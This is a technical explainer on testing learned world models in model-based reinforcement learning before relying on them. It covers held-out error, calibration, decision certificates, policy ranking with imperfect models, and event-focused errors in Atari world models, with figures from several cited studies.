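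## How can a learned model be tested before it is relied on?

The standard way to test whether a model is accurate enough to reuse for a new task is to measure its prediction error on held-out transitions. This test needs no new data, and it detects a model that has memorised its training set. But the held-out transitions come from the policies that collected the data, while the developer wants to use the model to find or evaluate a different policy.

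Which data is held out affects how much the test reveals. Neighbouring transitions in an episode are almost identical, so if a developer holds out a random tenth of them, most will have a near-copy in the training set. Holding out whole episodes avoids this. A developer can also train on older policies' data and test on the newest policy's, as Janner and colleagues did, to see how quickly the error grows as the policy changes.

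However, a log can't contain data from a policy that hasn't been trained yet, and the new policy may exploit errors that the log doesn't reveal. Validation TD error, the equivalent test for critics, has the same limitation. The test can also be too strict. *Mismatched No More*, a paper on training the model and the policy together, points out that an agent may never act in ways that expose an inaccurate model's errors.

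### Better predictions without better control

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well held-out accuracy predicts reward. They trained 1,000 models for cart-pole and 2,400 for the half-cheetah with PETS, and averaged the reward that the PETS planner earned with each model over ten trials. Their measure of accuracy was the likelihood, which is high when the model's bell curves put a lot of probability near the recorded next states. These are the correlations between likelihood and reward:

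| Source of the held-out data | Cart-pole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| An expert policy | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| A PETS agent | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Points spread over all states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the highest correlation leaves about two thirds of the variation in reward unexplained. The most informative data differed between the two tasks, so a developer could not have known in advance which data to use. The correlations rose somewhat when the researchers measured likelihood on unbroken stretches of a trajectory instead of shuffled transitions, where one outlier can dominate a batch.

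On cart-pole, longer training on data spread over the whole state space eventually made the models worse for control, while their held-out error was still slowly falling. Their error on data from a PETS agent gave an earlier warning, because it started to rise before the reward fell.

Lambert and colleagues also showed that a model can be accurate on held-out data and still lead to poor control. They took a cart-pole model that yielded a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its weights, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions stayed similar except around step 25. Because the researchers searched for the bad model deliberately, the result is weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces one.

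High accuracy isn't always necessary. On cart-pole, the reward reached its maximum well before the likelihood did, because the planner needed good predictions only near the states it used. The same models did worse when the goal was further from the centre of the track, where they had less data. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) likewise describes overfitting to the current policy's data as tolerable for a single task but critical once the environment changes. Wei, Lambert and colleagues survey a range of remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and note that the best way to train the model is still unresolved.

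### Counting outcomes inside the intervals

A model that predicts a distribution can also be tested for calibration, which means that events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Suppose a cheetah model gives a 90% interval for the forward speed on each of 200 held-out transitions. If the model is calibrated, about 180 of the recorded speeds should fall inside their intervals. If the transitions are also independent, the count will be between 172 and 188 about 95% of the time. A count of 150, or 75%, shows that the model is overconfident. If its errors follow a bell curve, the intervals need to be about 43% wider.

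Repeating the count for other intervals, such as 50% and 80%, gives a reliability curve, which compares the predicted and actual shares. Adding up the squared differences between these shares summarises the curve.

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, correct a miscalibrated model without retraining it:

1. They set aside part of the data as a calibration set.
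2. For each transition in that set, they find the percentile of the predicted distribution at which the real outcome fell.
3. They count how often the outcomes fell below each percentile and fit a simple function to the results.
4. They pass all later predictions through this function.

In the cheetah example, 12.5% of the recorded speeds might fall below the model's 5th percentile. The function then relabels that point as the 12.5th percentile, so the new 5th percentile is a lower speed.

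Malik and colleagues tested the effect on decisions with sales data from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A network predicted demand for 100 products over the next five days, and a planner chose how much to order. The score subtracts one point for every spoiled item and every item that a customer wanted but the shop had run out of:

| Planner | Spoiled | Out of stock | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3,148 | 17,358 | −20,506 |
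| Recalibrated model | 7,466 | 9,327 | −16,793 |
| Fixed rule: stock 1.5 times the expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | −25,516 |

Recalibration reduced the losses by 18% (the paper's text gives 14%). With the original model, the planner had ordered too little. They also recalibrated a version of PETS after every trial. It learned at least as fast as the original on three simulated tasks and reached near-optimal reward on the half-cheetah after about 180,000 steps, which they describe as a 50% reduction in data. The curves show only the best reward so far, as in the original PETS paper.

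### Why calibration may not survive a new policy

Suppose a delivery robot takes 90% of its steps on carpet, where it slips 5% of the time, and 10% on ice, where it slips 55% of the time. A model that always predicts a 10% chance of slipping is perfectly calibrated on this data. A planner then finds a shortcut where 80% of the steps are on ice. The model still predicts 10%, but the robot slips on 45% of its steps.

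Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average value for a policy, but their proof defines calibration over the states and actions of that same policy. Recalibrating on old data therefore gives no guarantee for a new policy. This is much less of a problem in the supermarket test, because customers' demand did not depend on how much the planner ordered. A robot's actions determine which states it reaches, so it needs fresh calibration data whenever its policy changes substantially. The PETS agent collected such data in every trial.

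The delivery robot's model was also useless for choosing a route, even before the policy changed, because it gave carpet and ice the same risk. A good model has to be calibrated and also sharp, meaning that its predictions distinguish between situations. As Malik and colleagues acknowledge, a badly calibrated model can still lead to good choices if it ranks the actions correctly.

### Certifying one decision

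A small prediction error can reverse a decision, and a large one can have no effect. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove this with two simple cases:

- Action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 49%. A model predicts 50% and 51%. Its largest error in total variation is 0.02, but it ranks the actions in the wrong order. The same construction works for an error of any size, however small.
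- The next state has two parts, and only the first affects the reward. The model predicts the first part perfectly and always gets the second wrong. Its total variation error is 1, the maximum, but it predicts the exact return of every policy.

They therefore test whether the evidence supports a specific choice, such as replacing a reference policy π₀ with a candidate π₁. Let C be the set of all possible worlds consistent with the data, and J_N(π) the return of policy π in world N. The candidate gets a certificate if

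$$\min_{N\in C}\big(J_N(\pi_1)-J_N(\pi_0)\big)>0$$

If the real world is in C, the candidate must be better. A candidate that fails may still be better, because there may be too little data to prove it.

The set C is easiest to construct for a task with a small number of states. Suppose there are *D* states and *m* combinations of state and action, and the researchers sample the result of each combination *n* times. With probability 1 − α, all the true transition probabilities lie within a total variation of

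$$a=\sqrt{\frac{D\log 2+\log(4m/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

from the observed frequencies. Finding the exact minimum over all these worlds can be hard, so Zhu and colleagues use a cautious shortcut. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and episodes last *H* steps, a transition error of *a* can change each policy's return by at most aH(H − 1)/2. A model that uses the observed frequencies can therefore certify any predicted advantage greater than aH(H − 1).

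This certificate requires a lot of data even in very small environments. With 16 states, four actions, four-step episodes and α = 0.05, certifying an advantage of 10% of the maximum return takes about 8,800 samples of each state-action pair, or 565,000 in total. With 12-step episodes, the total rises to 7.6 million. Researchers must also be able to put the system into any state as often as they like, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a robot.

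Some of this sampling is unavoidable. With a 5% error rate in each direction, any test needs at least 33 trials to tell whether an action succeeds 60% or 40% of the time, and at least 3,300 to tell 51% from 49%. But the certificate can be reused because it covers every policy in the task. In one experiment, a single audit of 664 samples supported 200 later comparisons. Testing each comparison separately would have taken 350,400 samples in total.

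### A cheaper check and its weak point

When the full certificate is impractical, Zhu and colleagues use earlier proposals whose real advantage is known. They measure the errors in the model's predicted advantages for those proposals, then subtract from each new prediction an allowance large enough to cover, say, 95% of those errors. If new proposals resemble the earlier ones, at most 5% of all proposals will be both accepted and harmful, apart from errors in estimating the model's own prediction.

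If the rule accepts only one proposal in ten, the guarantee still allows half of the accepted ones to be harmful. The guarantee may also fail if a new planner makes different kinds of proposals. Raw confidence scores and disagreement between networks give no such guarantee until someone has checked them against real errors in this way.

In artificial worlds with 16 states, accepting every proposal with a positive predicted advantage was harmful in 5.10% of 11,520 cases. Requiring the advantage to exceed the possible error reduced this to 0.30%. The strict certificate sometimes accepted no proposals when data was scarce.

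The less demanding rule was also tested on language models that call software functions, where a world model proposed changes to each call. With one language model, the average success rate across three benchmarks was 63% without the world model, 51% when the agent accepted every change, and 92% with the rule. The best competing rule reached 80%. The formal certificate doesn't apply in this setting, so these results support the approach but not the guarantee.

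Testing a model under one policy also provides little evidence about its reliability under another unless the two policies are very similar. Suppose that in every state, a new policy chooses a different action from the old one at most 1% of the time. Over a ten-step episode, the states the two policies visit can still differ enough to add 2.2 to the worst-case error, when the maximum return is 10.

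### Ranking policies with a wrong model

Suppose two policies have real returns of 100 and 90, and a model predicts 80 and 72. The predictions are off by 20 and 18, but the predicted difference is off by only 2 and the order is right. A model with similar errors on every policy can therefore rank the policies well and avoid the reversed rankings that make a model exploitable.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this on a running cheetah and a walking robot. For each task, they trained policies with three model-free methods and kept 45 versions from different stages. They fitted five networks to 500,000 transitions and ran every policy 128 times in the learned model, for 500 steps each. Fifty real episodes per policy gave the returns for comparison. (The "real" environment here was the simulator.)

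The model ordered about 98% of the pairs of policies correctly for the cheetah and 90% for the walker. Its predicted returns were less accurate. The best walker policy had a real return of 171, but the model predicted no more than 136.5 for any policy. For two walker policies from the same training run, the error in the predicted difference between their returns was only 11% of their two separate errors combined. For the cheetah it was 67%, which means far less of the error cancelled out.

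Good average rankings don't guarantee that the top choice is good. As the number of walker candidates grew from 8 to 32, the normalised loss from picking the model's top-ranked candidate rose from 0.047 to 0.083, which is consistent with the optimizer's curse, but there was no such increase for the cheetah.

Ariq and Ahmad then used a small number of real episodes to correct the model's rankings. They compared this with testing the candidates only in real episodes and repeatedly dropping the worst ones. Lower losses are better:

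| Method | Real episodes | Loss, cheetah | Loss, walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.069 |
| Model with corrections | 16 | 0.0031 | 0.032 |
| Model with corrections | 32 | 0.0031 | 0.019 |
| Model with corrections | 64 | 0.0001 | 0.018 |
| Real episodes only | 16 | 0.0144 | 0.036 |
| Real episodes only | 32 | 0.0048 | 0.028 |
| Real episodes only | 64 | 0.0014 | 0.012 |

The model helped most when real episodes were scarce. For the walker, real testing alone was better with 64 episodes. For the cheetah, the model was already so good that noisy corrections from 16 or 32 real episodes made the resulting choice slightly worse.

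The small audits were much less useful for proving that a choice was right. Even with 64 real episodes, the method could certify only 13.2% of its decisions for the cheetah and none for the walker. The researchers had hoped to save data by starting both policies from the same state, so that the model would make the same error on both. But the policies soon moved differently, and the correlation between their errors was only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.090 for the walker.

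None of the 45 policies had trained inside the model. When the researchers trained ten of them in it for another 500 updates, the average real return fell by 22 for the cheetah and 29 for the walker, while the predicted return fell by only 5 and 17. In one case, the real return dropped by more than half and the predicted return barely changed. The method detected none of the resulting ranking errors with two or four audits per comparison. With eight, it detected two thirds of them for the cheetah but none for the walker. A model that ranks existing policies well may therefore be unsafe for training new ones.

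### Errors at the moments that matter

Errors in predicted returns often come from only a few steps. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) located these steps in world models that generate Atari images. Each model started from real frames and predicted the next 60 steps for a recorded sequence of actions. A separate network read rewards and game endings from the images. Liu and Tang then replaced selected predicted frames with the real ones and measured how much of the error in the return disappeared.

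They first replaced the frames around events, which are steps where the player scored or the game ended. In the median case, this removed 70% of the error, while replacing the same number of random steps removed 17%. Replacing the frames around events removed more error than replacing random steps in 39 of the 44 combinations of model and data that passed their reliability checks. In the game Freeway, replacing an average of 2.8 of the 60 steps removed 69% of one model's error.

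Image quality did not reveal these errors. The models generated frames about as accurately during events as at other steps, and replacing the frames with the largest pixel errors removed only 15% of the error in the return. A single missed point may change very few pixels.

On Freeway, a standard deterministic model showed 9% of the rewards at the right step. Allowing for a shift of up to eight steps raised this only to 15%, so most of the missing rewards were left out rather than shown late. A diffusion model, which builds each image by gradually removing noise, showed 94% of the rewards and cut the error in the return from 0.60 to 0.15.

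The same events affected planning. The researchers ranked eight possible plans from each of 150 game states. When they restored the real frames around the events, the median loss from choosing the wrong plan fell from 0.565 to 0.141.

There were exceptions. In Boxing, one model predicted an average return of 6.67 when the true average was 2.31, and most of the error came from false rewards at steps with no real event. The model's own reward predictor did not show this pattern. In Ms. Pac-Man, replacing events did no better than replacing random steps for two of the three models. False rewards may also be more common in practice, because this test used recorded actions, while a planner searches for actions with high predicted rewards.

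### Which test for which use

| Test | Fresh real data | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out episodes | None | Short predictions close to the logged states |
| Rewards and endings at recorded events | None | Planning with behaviour similar to the log |
| Calibration | Some from each new policy | Planning that takes risk into account, as long as the checks continue |
| Model's ranking compared with real returns | Dozens of episodes | Choosing among existing policies |
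| Two policies compared directly | From about a dozen to hundreds of episode pairs | Replacing one policy with the other |
| Certificate over all consistent worlds | Many samples of every state and action | Any choice in a small task whose dynamics don't change |

A developer who needs to rank policies can use the model to pick the leading candidates, then test those in real episodes. This gives a reasonable choice but doesn't guarantee the best one, which is acceptable if a slightly worse policy does little harm.

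A model used to train a policy must be tested repeatedly, because every update changes the policy. Held-out error and calibration can show that the model is good enough to begin training. After that, the developer has to run the policy in the real environment periodically, and stop or collect more data if the real return falls below the predicted return.

The simplest way to decide whether a new policy should replace an old one is to run both. This works for any agent and assumes nothing about the model. If returns lie between 0 and 1,000, a formula from Zhu and colleagues requires about 600 pairs of episodes to certify an average advantage of 100 at 95% confidence, because it allows for the worst possible variation. If the differences in return have a standard deviation of 200 and roughly follow a bell curve, an ordinary confidence interval needs only about 13 pairs, but it could miss a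 rare disaster.

Where errors are dangerous, the developer needs a separate limit on the failure rate, measured in the conditions where the agent will work. A high average return doesn't show that a policy is safe, since a faster policy can earn more on average and also crash more often. Well-calibrated predictions of single steps aren't enough either. If the real next state falls outside the predicted range once in 1,000 steps, and these misses are independent, a 1,000-step episode has a 63% chance of at least one miss. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of episodes takes 299 episodes without a failure, and the full test has to be repeated whenever the policy changes.
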